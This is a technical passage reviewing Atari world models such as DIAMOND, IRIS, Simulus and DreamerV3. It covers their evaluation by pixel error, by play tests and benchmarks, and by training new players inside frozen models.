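After each estimate, the model moves the noisy value towards the estimate by the same fraction as the noise falls. Going from σ = 2 to σ = 1 halves the noise, so the value moves halfway from 1.20 to 0.29, which gives 0.75. If the model stopped after one step, the pixel would be grey, but after three steps it is white. A random starting value of −1.2 would have made it black. In a complete frame, the network processes all the noisy pixels together, so it can draw the whole ball in one position.

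Alonso and colleagues observed this difference in Boxing. The model receives the actions of the white boxer, which the agent controls, but the black boxer's moves are unpredictable. When the model removed the noise in a single step, the white boxer was sharp and the black one was a blur of several possible positions. With three steps, both were sharp. The researchers used three steps in all their main experiments.

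Image generators commonly take dozens or hundreds of denoising steps. Three are enough here because of a training method that Karras and colleagues published in 2022, which varies the network's task with the noise level. When the noise is weak, the model keeps most of the noisy frame and the network supplies a correction, but when the noise is strong, the network generates nearly the whole frame. The older standard method trains the network to predict the noise at every noise level. If a frame is almost entirely noise, the network can do this by returning its input, which gives a poor first denoising step. In Breakout rollouts of up to 1,000 steps, the older method drifted further from the real game with ten denoising steps than the newer one did with one.

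DIAMOND's memory is as short as that of the 2015 feedforward network. To test DIAMOND on a more complex game, the researchers trained a larger version on recordings of Counter-Strike, a three-dimensional shooting game. If the player walked up to a wall that hid the surroundings, the model could then show a different weapon or another part of the map.

### Do small details affect play?

To compare visual detail, Alonso and colleagues trained DIAMOND's model and IRIS on the same 100,000 frames of expert play in each of three games. In the IRIS rollouts, some details changed between frames. An enemy in Asterix turned into a reward, back into an enemy, and into a reward again. The bricks and score in Breakout were inconsistent, as were the small blue rewards on the road in Road Runner. DIAMOND's rollouts had none of these faults, and in Breakout its predicted score rose by the correct seven points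 when the ball broke a red brick.

These details take up only a few pixels, but an agent should collect rewards and avoid enemies, so it learns poorly from a model that confuses the two. The scores below are averages over five runs per game, except those in the last column, which come from a single run.

| Game | IRIS (16 tokens) | DIAMOND, three steps | DIAMOND, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 3,699 | 6,687 |
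| Breakout | 84 | 133 | 51 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 20,673 | 5,084 |
| Boxing | 70 | 87 | 42 |

DIAMOND's agent scored higher than the IRIS agent in all four games. Because the two agents learn in similar ways, the researchers attribute the difference to the world model. This is probably at least partly right, since giving IRIS more tokens also raised its Asterix score, to 1,890. But better images didn't always go with higher scores. The IRIS agent outscored DIAMOND's by 2,034 to 288 in Demon Attack and by 13,074 to 4,702 in Battle Zone.

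The comparison between one and three steps should be the cleaner test because it keeps the agent the same. In Boxing, as expected, the score halved when the opponent was blurred. In Breakout, however, the score fell by more than half with one step, even though the researchers had found that one step was enough to model the game accurately. In Asterix, which they cite for its small details, the agent did much better with one step. Some of these differences may be chance, since there was only one run per game. The choice of games also favours three steps, because the researchers tested the ten games in which the three-step version had done best. A score that was high partly by luck will tend to be lower in another run, whatever the number of steps.

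The evidence that visual details matter is strongest where researchers can identify a specific detail and its effect on the reward, as with the enemies in Asterix. There is weaker evidence that sharper frames generally produce better players.

### Plausible frames and correct frames

A sharp frame from one of these models shows that the model has learned what the game's frames look like and can draw one without blending several possible futures. The frame is plausible, but the real game may have continued differently. The IRIS rollouts of Pong are both plausible and correct, because they match the frames that the emulator produced for the same actions. The Kung Fu Master rollouts are only plausible, because they show four different groups of opponents arriving and at most one can match the real game.

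Predicted frames can also stay plausible long after they stop being correct. Alonso and colleagues compared DIAMOND's Breakout rollouts with 400 recorded games, using the same starting frames and actions for 1,000 steps, or 67 seconds of play. The predicted frames drifted from the real ones but still looked like Breakout. The pixels differed because the predicted games had taken another course, whereas with the older diffusion method the colours had shifted.

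The blur in the older models at least marked where a prediction was uncertain. In a sampled frame, a ball in the wrong place looks as sharp as one in the right place, so someone watching a single rollout can't tell which it is. Running the model several times from the same frame shows which parts of the picture vary.

Squared error is a poor measure of a model that predicts one sharp ball, drawn at random from the ball's possible positions. Even if the model has learned the probabilities of those positions perfectly, its average error is twice that of a blurred frame that averages over them, although the sharp frame is a better picture of the game.

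When several futures are possible, a fairer test is whether the model generates each of them as often as the game does. For Kung Fu Master, one could save many emulator states in which the player stands alone on the screen, let the game continue from each, and count which opponents arrive. A few hundred rollouts of an accurate model should give similar counts. The four rollouts from IRIS show that the model can produce different futures, but they are too few to show whether it produces, say, three opponents at once as often as the game does.

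A model that matches the overall frequencies can still get the effect of an action wrong. Alonso and colleagues trained a version of DIAMOND's model on motorway videos, with the car's steering and acceleration as actions. When they gave it the action "slow down", the car in front came closer, because the model predicted that the traffic ahead had stopped. In the recordings, drivers presumably often slowed down because the traffic did, and the model had learned to associate the action with slower traffic. The predicted frames are plausible, since traffic often stops on motorways, but braking doesn't cause the cars ahead to stop.

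## Measuring predictions by pixel error and by play

A predicted frame can be sharp and plausible but still wrong, so judging a predictor means comparing its frames with those from the real game. Oh et al. gave their two networks and two baselines the actions from recorded games and computed the squared error over 100-step rollouts.

One baseline, the plain network without convolution, passes the last frame through four fully connected layers of 400, 2,048, 2,048 and 400 units and appends the action at the second layer. It has about 87 million weights, nearly as many as the recurrent network, but more than nine-tenths of them connect the pixels to the two layers of 400 units. The first layer reduces the whole screen to 400 numbers. In all five games, the network's rollouts soon went wrong. In Seaquest it predicted only the average image of the game, and in Space Invaders its predictions were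 almost copies of the last frame it had received.

The other baseline was the feedforward network without the action input. Both of the researchers' networks had lower errors than both baselines in every game. Except in Seaquest, their lead over the no-action network was small because the player's object is small. If a 50-pixel object disappears from the prediction, 0.15% of the screen is wrong. The researchers don't say why Seaquest is different. One possible reason is that the submarine can move in all directions, whereas the chicken in Freeway only goes up and down. A good player nearly always sends the chicken up, so a network can often guess its move without the action input.

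The reviewers were not impressed by the comparison. The version they read had only baselines that ignored the action, and one reviewer wrote that beating these was not surprising. In their reply, Oh and colleagues added a plain network that receives the action and described it as a stronger baseline. It is stronger in principle, but it is not hard to beat either, because it outputs the average image.

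### When a low error is misleading

The worse model can even have the lower squared error. Chiappa and colleagues called the error misleading in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, because networks that lost the ball had as low an error over long rollouts as those that drew it more often.

Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, tested whether such cases are rare and large pixel errors usually mark the moments that matter. They used the world models of DIAMOND, IRIS and Simulus, a token-based agent by Cohen and colleagues. They started each model and the real game from the same frames and gave both the same 60 actions. For each game, they had trained a detector on real play to identify from two successive frames whether the player had just gained or lost reward, or whether the game had ended. They added up the rewards it detected in the predicted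 frames and compared this predicted return with the real one.

They then replaced some of the predicted frame pairs with real ones and measured how much of the error in the return disappeared. The table gives medians over 44 combinations of model and game in which the detector was reliable. They replaced the same number of pairs for every row.

| Frame pairs replaced | Share of the return error removed |
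|---|---|
| Those at and next to a real reward or the end of a game | 70% |
| Random ones | 17% |
| Those with the largest squared error | 15% |

Replacing the frames with the largest squared error did no better than replacing random ones. Two other common image measures, one for structure and one for perceived similarity, did no better than squared error. The median pixel error of frames around rewards was 0.85 times that of other frames. In Freeway, replacing fewer than three of DIAMOND's 60 steps removed 69% of the error.

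Some clustering of errors at rewards is unavoidable, because a missed reward can only be restored at the step where it should have appeared. But the model sometimes also invented rewards elsewhere. In Boxing, DIAMOND's frames gave an average return of 6.67 where the real one was 2.31, and most of that error lay away from the real scoring events. More surprisingly, pixel error did not help to find the faulty steps in either direction.

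### Letting a trained player use the predictions

Oh and colleagues had a second test, which measures the predictions by what a player can do with them. They took a DQN that had learned the game from real frames and replaced its view of the game with predicted frames:

1. DQN receives the last four predicted frames and chooses an action, with a 5% probability of a random one.
2. The network uses this action to predict the next frame, while the real game carries out the same action.
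3. After n steps, the researchers give the network the latest real frames, and it starts a new rollout from them.

DQN never receives a real frame. The networks don't predict rewards, so the score comes from the real game running alongside. The researchers varied n from 1 to 100 and averaged the scores of 30 games at each value. At n = 1, every frame DQN receives is one prediction away from the real game, while at n = 100 it plays for 6.7 seconds on uncorrected predictions.

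Predicted frames lowered DQN's scores, but the drop was small in all five games when resets came every few steps. With 100 steps between resets, DQN still did much better than random play in three of the five games. Over long rollouts, the two networks beat both baselines by a much wider margin in game score than in squared error.

The researchers think the likely reason is that their networks are better at predicting the object the player controls. If the submarine in Seaquest disappears from the predicted frames, only a few dozen pixels add to the squared error, but DQN loses the position it needs to aim and to avoid being hit. The test by play therefore measures an error by its effect on DQN's choices. A wrong shade of blue in the sea may not change those choices, in which case it doesn't affect the score.

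Testing by play also reveals errors that can go unnoticed when the actions are recorded. In the pixel test, the actions come from a player who was watching the real game, so they remain sensible however badly the model predicts. In the test by play, DQN reacts to the predicted frames. If the network places an enemy too far to the left, DQN shoots too far to the left, the shot misses in the real game, and the predicted game diverges further from the real one.

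A good score in this test depends on the player as well as the model. In Freeway, where random play almost never scores, a player that always pressed "up" without seeing the screen would sometimes get across and so easily beat random play. The two baselines help to rule this out, since a DQN that receives their frames is nearly blind and did much worse over long rollouts. Another useful control would be to keep showing the DQN the last real frame until the next reset. If it scored as well with that frozen frame as with the predictions, its score would not be evidence of the predictor's quality.

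A more serious limit is that DQN visits only some of the situations the game allows. It rarely swims into a corner full of sharks or lets its oxygen run out, so the network's predictions of these situations hardly affect the score. The training recordings also came from a DQN, so the test mostly covers situations the network has seen many times. The test goes a little further than the first of the five claims, because mistaken frames can lead DQN into unusual positions, but the resets soon bring the predictions back to the real game.

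Connecting a world model to a different player can reveal failures that its original player does not. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models of five Pong agents and connected them to a player trained separately on the real game. The agents' original players had produced consistent-looking rollouts. With the new player, the ball vanished in one model, the paddle vanished in DIAMOND's, and the paddle failed to respond to the action in another. The researchers picked these examples from 512-step rollouts, so they show which failures occur but not how often.

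*WorldModelGym*, a recent benchmark from the AI company Reka, uses a more standard form of the 2015 play test. Its first version covers 49 Atari games among its 125 tasks. A fixed player acts in the real game but sees only the model's frames, and the model is updated with real frames at set intervals. The benchmark reports the fraction of the player's normal score that remains, so if the player falls from 1,000 points to 600, the model scores 0.6. Reka supplies the player and trains it before any model is tested, because a player trained inside the model being tested could learn to avoid situations the model predicts badly, which would inflate its score. The player also has to be good, because a random player scores the same whatever frames it sees.

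In a later version, Reka replaced this with a multiple-choice test. The model receives a short history and five action sequences, whose results in the real environment are already known, and predicts the total reward of each. The benchmark picks the sequence with the highest prediction and computes

regret = (best real reward − real reward of the picked sequence) / (best real reward − real reward of the baseline)

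where the baseline is a random sequence. In Reka's example, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33 points. A model that picks the second-best has a regret of (620 − 272) / (620 − 33), or 0.59. This requires much less computation than a full search for the best plan, and it tests directly whether the model can rank different actions from the same state. But the actions no longer depend on what the model predicts along the way, so the test misses the drift that develops when a player reacts to faulty frames, which Reka acknowledges. The 2015 networks couldn't take it at all, since they don't predict reward.

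### Using predictions to explore

A predictor may also be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. For the exploration experiment, Oh and colleagues needed to predict only the next frame. Whenever DQN would have made a random move, it instead chose the action whose predicted frame it had "visited" least often recently.

To count visits, the agent keeps its d most recent frames, x(1) to x(d). For each available action a, the network predicts the next frame p(a), and the agent computes

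N(a) = Σi k(p(a), x(i))

k(p, x) = exp( −Σj min( max( (pj − xj)² − δ, 0 ), 1 ) / σ )

where i runs over the stored frames and j over the pixels. It takes the action with the smallest N(a). Identical frames have a similarity k of 1, and the similarity falls towards zero as more pixels differ. Counting exact matches would be useless, because a predicted frame is almost never identical to a stored one in every pixel.

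The threshold δ was 50 in every game except Freeway, where it was 0, and σ was 100 throughout. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a threshold of 50 ignores differences of up to seven levels, so small flaws in the prediction don't count. Any difference of eight levels or more counts as 1, so the inner sum is close to the number of pixels that differ by at least that much. A frame that differs from a stored one in 20 of its 7,056 pixels has a similarity of exp(−0.2) = 0.82, and one that differs in 300 pixels has a similarity of 0.05.

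Suppose the player's figure has stood still for 20 frames while nothing else moved. Staying put gives N = 20, while a step to a new place that changes 20 pixels gives N = 20 × 0.82 = 16.4, so the agent moves. The memory covers only 1.3 seconds of play at 20 frames, or 13 seconds at the 200 frames used in Qbert, so the rule mainly drives the agent away from where it has just been.

In Freeway, the randomly exploring player stayed near the bottom of the road, so it took 460,000 steps to reach its first reward, compared with 86 for the guided player. Guided exploration had a more mixed effect on final scores. The table shows average scores over 100 games after training, with standard errors in brackets. The last column comes from a control in which the real emulator supplied the next frame for each action.

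| Game | Random exploration | Guided by the network | Guided by the emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 3,876 (106) | 8,238 (498) | 7,969 (496) |
| Ms Pacman | 2,281 (53) | 2,522 (57) | 2,702 (92) |
| Freeway | 30.9 (0.2) | 32.2 (0.2) | 32.2 (0.2) |
| Seaquest | 13,119 (538) | 13,265 (577) | 13,002 (498) |
| Space Invaders | 698 (20) | 681 (23) | 708 (17) |

Guided exploration more than doubled the score in Qbert, raised it by 11% in Ms Pacman and by 4% in Freeway, and made no clear difference in the other two games. The standard errors cover variation between plays of the same game but not between training runs, so the small gains are less certain than they look. Even the improved Qbert score was below the 10,596 points DeepMind had published for a DQN with a larger network and more training data.

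One reviewer asked for the emulator control as a sanity check, and the researchers replied that they had already run it. The emulator's perfect predictions did about as well as the network's in every game except perhaps Ms Pacman, so the network's one-step predictions were good enough for this rule. The rule itself brought no gain in Seaquest and Space Invaders, so a better predictor would not have helped in those games.

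The control also addresses another reviewer's objection that the DQN whose play was recorded had already done the exploring. The exploration rule still doubled the score in Qbert when it used the emulator, which contains nothing learned from those recordings. So the rule's benefit can't come only from what the model learned from the DQN's play.

But the objection still applies to the steps needed to train the model. If the exploration network learned from the usual 500,000 recorded frames, then collecting its training data took more steps than random exploration needed to find the first reward in Freeway, even without counting the training of the DQN that made the recordings. Oh and colleagues replied that fixed recordings had let them compare their two network designs, and that they had aimed to show higher final scores. The final scores support that narrower claim in three games. The 86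 steps show only how fast an agent can explore when it already has a model, not how fast it could explore while learning one.

### Reporting a predictor today

Four additions to the usual error figure would prevent most of these misreadings, and all are cheap on Atari.

1. **Score a copy of the last frame.** The last real frame, repeated unchanged, should go through the same test as the model. Because so much of an Atari screen stands still, this copy has a low error over short horizons. Maheshwari (2026), in *Prediction or Persistence?*, shows how much such a comparison can change the reading of a score. In 27,000 trials with household videos, a model had to pick the true continuation of a clip from eleven candidates. One version of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that predicts internal codes, was right 43.7% of the time, against 9.1% for guessing. With its predictor switched off, so that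 it picked the clip most similar to what it had just processed, it was still right 39.6% of the time. For the newer V-JEPA 2.1, the figures were 73.6% and 44.4%, so there the predictor made a large contribution. These videos involve no actions, and picking a clip is easier than drawing a frame, but the same check works for any predictor. In *Learning How a Body Moves* (2026), a study of animated characters, a pixel model's predicted figures overlapped the real ones slightly less well than a copy of the first frame did.

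Over long horizons, the average frame of the recording is a harder baseline to beat than a copy of the last observed frame. If a pixel has variance v, and r is the correlation between its values k steps apart, the expected squared error at step k is 2v(1 − r) for the copy and v for the average. The copy is better only while r is above 0.5. Once the values are uncorrelated, the copy's error is twice that of the average, so a model that beats only the copy at step 100 may have learned very little.

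2. **Compare with a model that lacks the action.** Oh and colleagues trained a separate network for this. A cheaper check is to give the finished model the wrong actions and see how much its error rises. *CLAW* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for models that infer hidden actions from video, and warns that it can be high for a bad reason, since an inferred action may also carry information about the scene it came from. Recorded joystick actions don't have this problem. The two checks give different numbers, however. A network trained without the action learns to average over the possible moves, while a network with a wrong action draws the player's object sharply in the wrong place, which costs up to twice as much squared error.

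A prediction can change with the action and still be wrong. *SelfWAM* (2026), on robot control, measures how much a model's predicted futures differ when only the actions change, and notes that this shows sensitivity to the action, not physical correctness. A model that predicted a submarine moving left whenever the player pressed "right" would pass. On Atari, the emulator can supply the correct frame for every action to compare with the prediction.

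3. **Report errors per object.** Lu and colleagues use a formula in training that also works as a measure. Let m be 1 for the pixels the ball really occupies and 0 elsewhere. The ball's error is then

   Σj mj (xj − pj)² / max(1, Σj mj)

   where x is the real frame and p the predicted one. Leaving out a white eight-pixel ball on a black background gives an error of 1, compared with 0.00024 when averaged over the whole screen. Because m marks only the true position, a second ball drawn elsewhere adds nothing, so one should also check the places where the model has drawn a ball. *WorldOracle* (2026) follows the same principle for robots: it gives the model the actions of a real recording and scores the area where the robot touches things separately. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) gives the reason for such measures, which is that a model can get a good image score by repainting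 a static scene in which the hidden object never reappears.

Rewards should be counted separately. In Freeway, a predictor that Liu and Tang trained with squared error showed only 9% of the real rewards at the right step and 15% within eight steps of it, so most were missing, not just mistimed. A diffusion model trained on the same data showed 94%. The same network did equally well when trained with squared error to give a single answer, so the diffusion model's advantage didn't come from drawing one possible future at random.

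4. **Give the error at several horizons.** An average over all 100 steps would have hidden the trade-off between short and long rollouts that Chiappa and colleagues found. The baselines need the same treatment. At a horizon of one second, the smaller version of V-JEPA 2 that Maheshwari tested was right 45.2% of the time, and copying was right 50.0% of the time, although the model was ahead over all horizons together. One should also give horizons in seconds of play, because the length of a step varies from paper to paper.

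## Training a new player inside the model

A DQN that plays on predicted frames has already learned the game, so its score measures how much the predictions mislead a good player. The third of the five claims is that a beginner can learn the game from the predictions alone and then play the real one well. This is more demanding because the model has to predict rewards as well as frames, and it has to be accurate for a beginner's poor moves as well as for expert play.

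### The loop

Agents that learn in a world model usually repeat four steps:

1. The current player, which starts out moving at random, plays the real game for a while, and the program records the frames, actions and rewards.
2. The program trains the world model on all its recordings.
3. The player practises in the model. It starts from a recorded frame and chooses an action, the model predicts the next frame and the reward, and the player chooses again. A learning algorithm adjusts the player so that it earns more of the predicted reward.
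4. The improved player returns to the real game, and the loop starts again.

Researchers call the third step imagined play. The scheme goes back to Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1990.

To train SimPLe, Kaiser and colleagues went through the loop 15 times. A random player supplied the first 6,400 real steps, and each round added 6,400 more, for a total of 102,400, or just under two hours of play. The players took 15.2 million steps in the model, about 148 for every real step. At normal speed, those steps would last almost twelve days.

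The rounds are necessary because a random player sees little of most games. The model can't learn what happens in the later stages until the player is good enough to reach them. Kaiser and colleagues found the rounds crucial in games where random play didn't explore enough.

Imagined play was also kept short to limit the buildup of errors. Each rollout started from a randomly chosen recorded frame and ran for 50 steps, a little over three seconds. A player trained this way would never learn about later rewards, so at the last step the program added an estimate of the remaining score. Rollouts of 25 steps worked about as well, and rollouts of 100 steps worked slightly worse. In Seaquest, rollouts of 1,000 steps that didn't start from random recorded frames gave much worse results.

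A high score from this loop is weaker evidence for the third claim than it seems, because the player keeps returning to the emulator, and each return corrects the model in the situations the player has just reached.

### Short and long imagined play

Imagined play can also be almost useless, even with a perfect model. In *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018) gave a DQN a copy of the emulator as its world model. A DQN normally stores the steps it has played and trains on random samples of them. This one also took 100 imagined steps for each real one and added them to the same store. The researchers tested it on six games with sticky actions, with 100,000 real frames per game, and repeated every experiment 30 times.

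At first, each imagined step started from a different recorded state, as in Sutton's original design. The player trained this way with the model beat an ordinary DQN that had the same amount of real play. But it had also trained much more, because it trained after every fourth step, real or imagined. The researchers therefore trained another DQN equally often, using only its real steps. In every game except Seaquest, this second DQN did nearly as well as the player with the perfect model.

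Holland and colleagues then kept the amount of training and imagined play the same but divided the 100 imagined steps differently, into 33 rollouts of 3 steps, 10 of 10, 2 of 50, or a single rollout of 100. In all six games, 100 separate steps did worst. With longer rollouts, the player clearly outscored the DQN that had only trained more, and it came close to a DQN trained on 10 million real frames.

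Their explanation is that a single step from a recorded state leads to a situation much like those already recorded. Suppose a recording of Pong shows the player missing the ball, and the player has since learned to reach it. One imagined step only moves the paddle slightly towards the ball, but in a rollout of 50 steps the player can return it and practise what follows, which no recording contains.

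With a learned model, longer rollouts contain larger errors. Holland and colleagues added a reward output to the 2015 feedforward network and trained it beforehand on recorded DQN play. In every game except Space Invaders, the player could still beat a DQN that had only been given more training, and rollouts longer than one step helped most. With this model, an intermediate rollout length was often best. In Asterix, for example, ten rollouts of ten steps did better than shorter or longer ones. In Space Invaders, the model had trouble predicting the bullets, and a player can't learn to score without them.

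The comparison doesn't count the recordings used to train that model. When the researchers trained the model during play instead, the player still consistently beat the DQN that had extra training in Asterix, Seaquest and Ms Pacman. They believed this was the first time learning a model had reduced the amount of real play an agent needed on Atari.

### Scores on Atari 100k

SimPLe followed a year later, and its 26 games and limit of 100,000 steps became the Atari 100k benchmark. Because points mean different things in different games, researchers convert each score to a human-normalized score:

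(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On the human-normalized scale, a random player gets 0 and the human reference player gets 1. In Pong, the random player's raw score is −20.7 and the human's is 14.6, so DIAMOND's 20.4 becomes (20.4 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 1.16. Even a perfect 21 would give only 1.18. In Breakout, the random score is 1.7 and the human score is 30.5, so DIAMOND's 132.5 becomes 4.54. A few games like Breakout can raise the mean a lot, so researchers also report the median and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

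The table shows agents that learn from imagined play and don't search ahead before each move. Micheli and colleagues report the figures for SimPLe and IRIS, and *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the others.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 |
| IRIS | 2022 | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 10 |
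| DIAMOND | 2024 | 1.46 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 11 |
| Simulus | 2025 | 1.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 12 |
| EASimulus | 2026 | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 12 |

IRIS was the first of these agents whose mean score was above the human level, at 1.046, but it beat the human player in only 10 of the 26 games. It scored less than about 0.3 in half of the games.

EASimulus extends Simulus by training its world model to also predict which parts of the observation are about to change. Its mean score is 0.21 higher than that of Simulus, and three of the 26 games account for the entire difference. The formula gives gains of 2.9 in Breakout, 1.6 in Krull and 1.1 in Assault, while gains and losses in the other 23 games cancel out. In May 2026, *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* reported an interquartile mean of 1.09 for another agent built on Simulus, compared with 0.99 for Simulus.

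Small differences in score are weak evidence that one agent is better than another, because the same agent gets different scores in different papers. DreamerV3, an agent by Hafner and colleagues that practises on predicted internal codes instead of frames, has a mean score of 1.12 in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), 1.15 in the table by Peng and colleagues, who used a reimplementation, and 1.25 in *NASDAQ* (2026).

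A high score doesn't require imagined play either. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) lists a mean of 2.25 for BBF, an agent that learns from its real steps without practising in a model. SimPLe initially learned faster than Rainbow, an improved DQN, in almost every game, but after other researchers tuned Rainbow for short training, each agent won 13 of the 26 games. As in the experiments of Holland and colleagues, training more on the same real steps could replace much of the benefit that had seemed to come from the model.

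### Five frozen models of Pong

To test a world model apart from the loop, one can freeze it and train a new agent inside it. Lu and colleagues did this with five agents. They first trained DreamerV3, DIAMOND, Simulus, TWISTER and STORM on Pong and got scores comparable to the published ones. TWISTER and STORM, like DreamerV3, practise on predicted codes. They then froze each agent's final world model and tested it in two ways.

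In the first test, which used a player trained separately on the real game, the ball or the paddle vanished in some models, and STORM's paddle didn't respond to the player's actions. The ball also moved in ways the game doesn't allow. In Simulus, it reversed direction in mid-flight without hitting anything, and in TWISTER it didn't bounce off the paddle as it should. The same kinds of failure occurred in more than one model.

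In the second test, a new player started from scratch and practised only in the frozen model, using the agent's original learning method. It then played 20 games of real Pong. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the final point difference ranges from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Player trained in the loop | New player trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
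| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the agents had been winning nearly every rally, but all five new players lost heavily. The new player from STORM's model scored no points, and the one from DreamerV3's model scored about two points in 20 games, which is no better than random play. The other three had learned something. The results of DIAMOND's new player varied so much from game to game (standard deviation 12.6) that it must have won at least one game.

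A lack of skilled play in the training data can't easily explain these losses, because each frozen model had learned from everything its agent recorded, including the skilled player's games. Lu and colleagues later trained new players in the same five frozen models, using the same method for each and only the predicted images. In DIAMOND's model, the new player's result fell from −9.6 to −19.7, while in TWISTER's it rose from −13.3 to −8.4. A poor result can therefore mean that the model is wrong or that the learning method doesn't suit it.

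The researchers also trained each agent only once. The variation they report is between games played by the same agent, so it doesn't show how much another training run would differ. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall result, since all five cases showed losses of 15 to 40 points, but the ranking of the models could easily change.

### All 26 games

Lu and colleagues repeated the second test on the whole Atari 100k benchmark for every agent except DIAMOND, which would have needed about 17 days of computing per game. The new player scored lower than the original in 23 of 26 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The few ties were in Freeway and Private Eye. In Freeway, neither DreamerV3's original player nor the new one ever crossed the road.

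These counts hide large differences in how much the new players lost. Applying the human-normalized formula to the published scores gives DreamerV3's original players a mean of 0.81 and its new players a mean of 0.27, most of it from Krull. For Simulus, the mean falls only from 1.73 to 1.29. The new players trained in the frozen Simulus models beat the human reference in nine games:

| Game | Human | Simulus, trained in the loop | Simulus, new player |
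|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 742 | 2,126 | 1,693 |
| Boxing | 12 | 97 | 67 |
| Breakout | 31 | 162 | 138 |
| Crazy Climber | 35,829 | 92,185 | 73,055 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 5,896 | 6,720 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 31.6 | 30.8 |
| James Bond | 303 | 605 | 423 |
| Krull | 2,666 | 6,143 | 7,444 |
| Road Runner | 7,845 | 33,255 | 27,545 |

In these games, the third claim holds very well for Simulus, at least in the single run available. A new player trained only on predictions played the real game better than the human reference. In Kangaroo, by contrast, the original player scored 8,220 points and the new one scored none.

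The mean of 1.29 is also higher than the 1.05 that IRIS reached with its loop intact. However, a skilled player first had to collect the data for Simulus's model, so this doesn't mean Simulus could do without the loop.

STORM's results look like a different kind of failure. Its new players scored exactly zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,800 points. A player that does so much worse than random is probably repeating some useless action. In every game except Breakout, the evaluation always used the player's preferred action, so nothing would have broken the repetition.

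### A loss for the ball

Because the ball was so often the object that went wrong in Pong, Lu and colleagues added a term for it to the training of each world model. The new loss is

image loss + λ · ball error + other losses

The ball error is the average squared error over the pixels the ball occupies in the recorded frame, and λ sets its weight. The researchers marked the ball by hand in a few of the 100,000 recorded frames, and SAM2, a program that follows objects through video, marked it in the rest. The model needs these marks only during training.

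All the models learned from the same recording of DIAMOND's play, with three training runs for each version. A new player then learned from the predicted images and played real Pong.

| World model | Without the ball term | With the ball term | Weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 | 0.1 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | 0.01 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 | 1 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | 0.01 |
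| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.01 |

The average result improved by 5.8 to 12 points in four of the five models. The exception was STORM. Its main fault was that the paddle didn't respond to the player's actions, which better prediction of the ball can't fix.

These gains probably overstate the ball term's benefit somewhat. For each model, the researchers tried three weights and kept the one that scored best in this same test. The best of three noisy averages tends to look good even if the ball term does nothing. With the weight λ set to 0.1 instead of 0.01, DIAMOND's average was −18.7, much worse than without the ball term.

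The choice of recording made at least as much difference as the ball term. With a recording of STORM's play instead, the average without the ball term rose from −16.8 to 1.0 for Simulus and fell from −9.6 to −19.7 for DIAMOND. The ball term still helped the same four models, by 2 to 5 points, but the best weight was different for three of them. Anyone using the method on a new game would have to find the best weight again and know in advance which object matters.

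The pictures and the results didn't improve together. DreamerV3's rollouts improved most clearly: the ball stayed visible, bounced off the paddle and followed a plausible path. Yet the players that learned from these images still lost by an average of 13.4 points. Simulus gained almost 12 points without any clear improvement in its rollouts. (There the researchers had applied the ball term only to the part that converts images into tokens, which doesn't learn how the ball moves.)

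### A model that only has to be right nearby

A beginner learns little from training in the model, yet the model also produced a player that wins 21 to 1. Lu and colleagues suggest that in the loop, the model only has to be accurate for play close to the current player's. It generates variations on the games this player has just played, and new recordings correct it as the player changes.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the ball bounces back when the paddle is just below it. The player learns that it can earn predicted points by stopping the paddle short. When it next plays real games, the ball goes past the paddle, and updating the model on recordings of these misses can remove the error. If the model is frozen, the error stays, and the player relies more on the false bounce as it practises.

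To test this explanation, the researchers ran the loop for one and a half times its normal length and stopped updating the model at different points. The player continued to practise in the model and play the real game.

| Agent | Frozen at half the normal length | Frozen at three quarters | Frozen at the full length | Never frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
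| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that continual correction explains part of the difference between the agents and their models. If it explained all of the difference, freezing the model should hurt every agent, and freezing it earlier should hurt more. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND did get worse, as did TWISTER, though less consistently. But DIAMOND did worst with the latest freeze, and Simulus did better with a frozen model than with one that wasn't frozen. Only STORM's results improved steadily with later freezing, and its results with the latest freeze were almost as good as with no freezing.

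DreamerV3 gives the clearest support. In the main experiment, its player scored −5.5 after the normal training length. When the model was frozen at that point and the player kept practising inside it, the score fell to −21, as one would expect if the player was learning to exploit errors that were no longer being corrected.

The results for DIAMOND suggest that the player's starting point matters too. An experienced player that kept practising in a frozen model still scored between 11.4 and 16.2, whereas the beginner ended at −9.6. An experienced player mostly stays in situations that are common in the recordings. A beginner first goes through a long period of bad play, but most of the recordings may come from a player that was already past it.

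### Planning without frames

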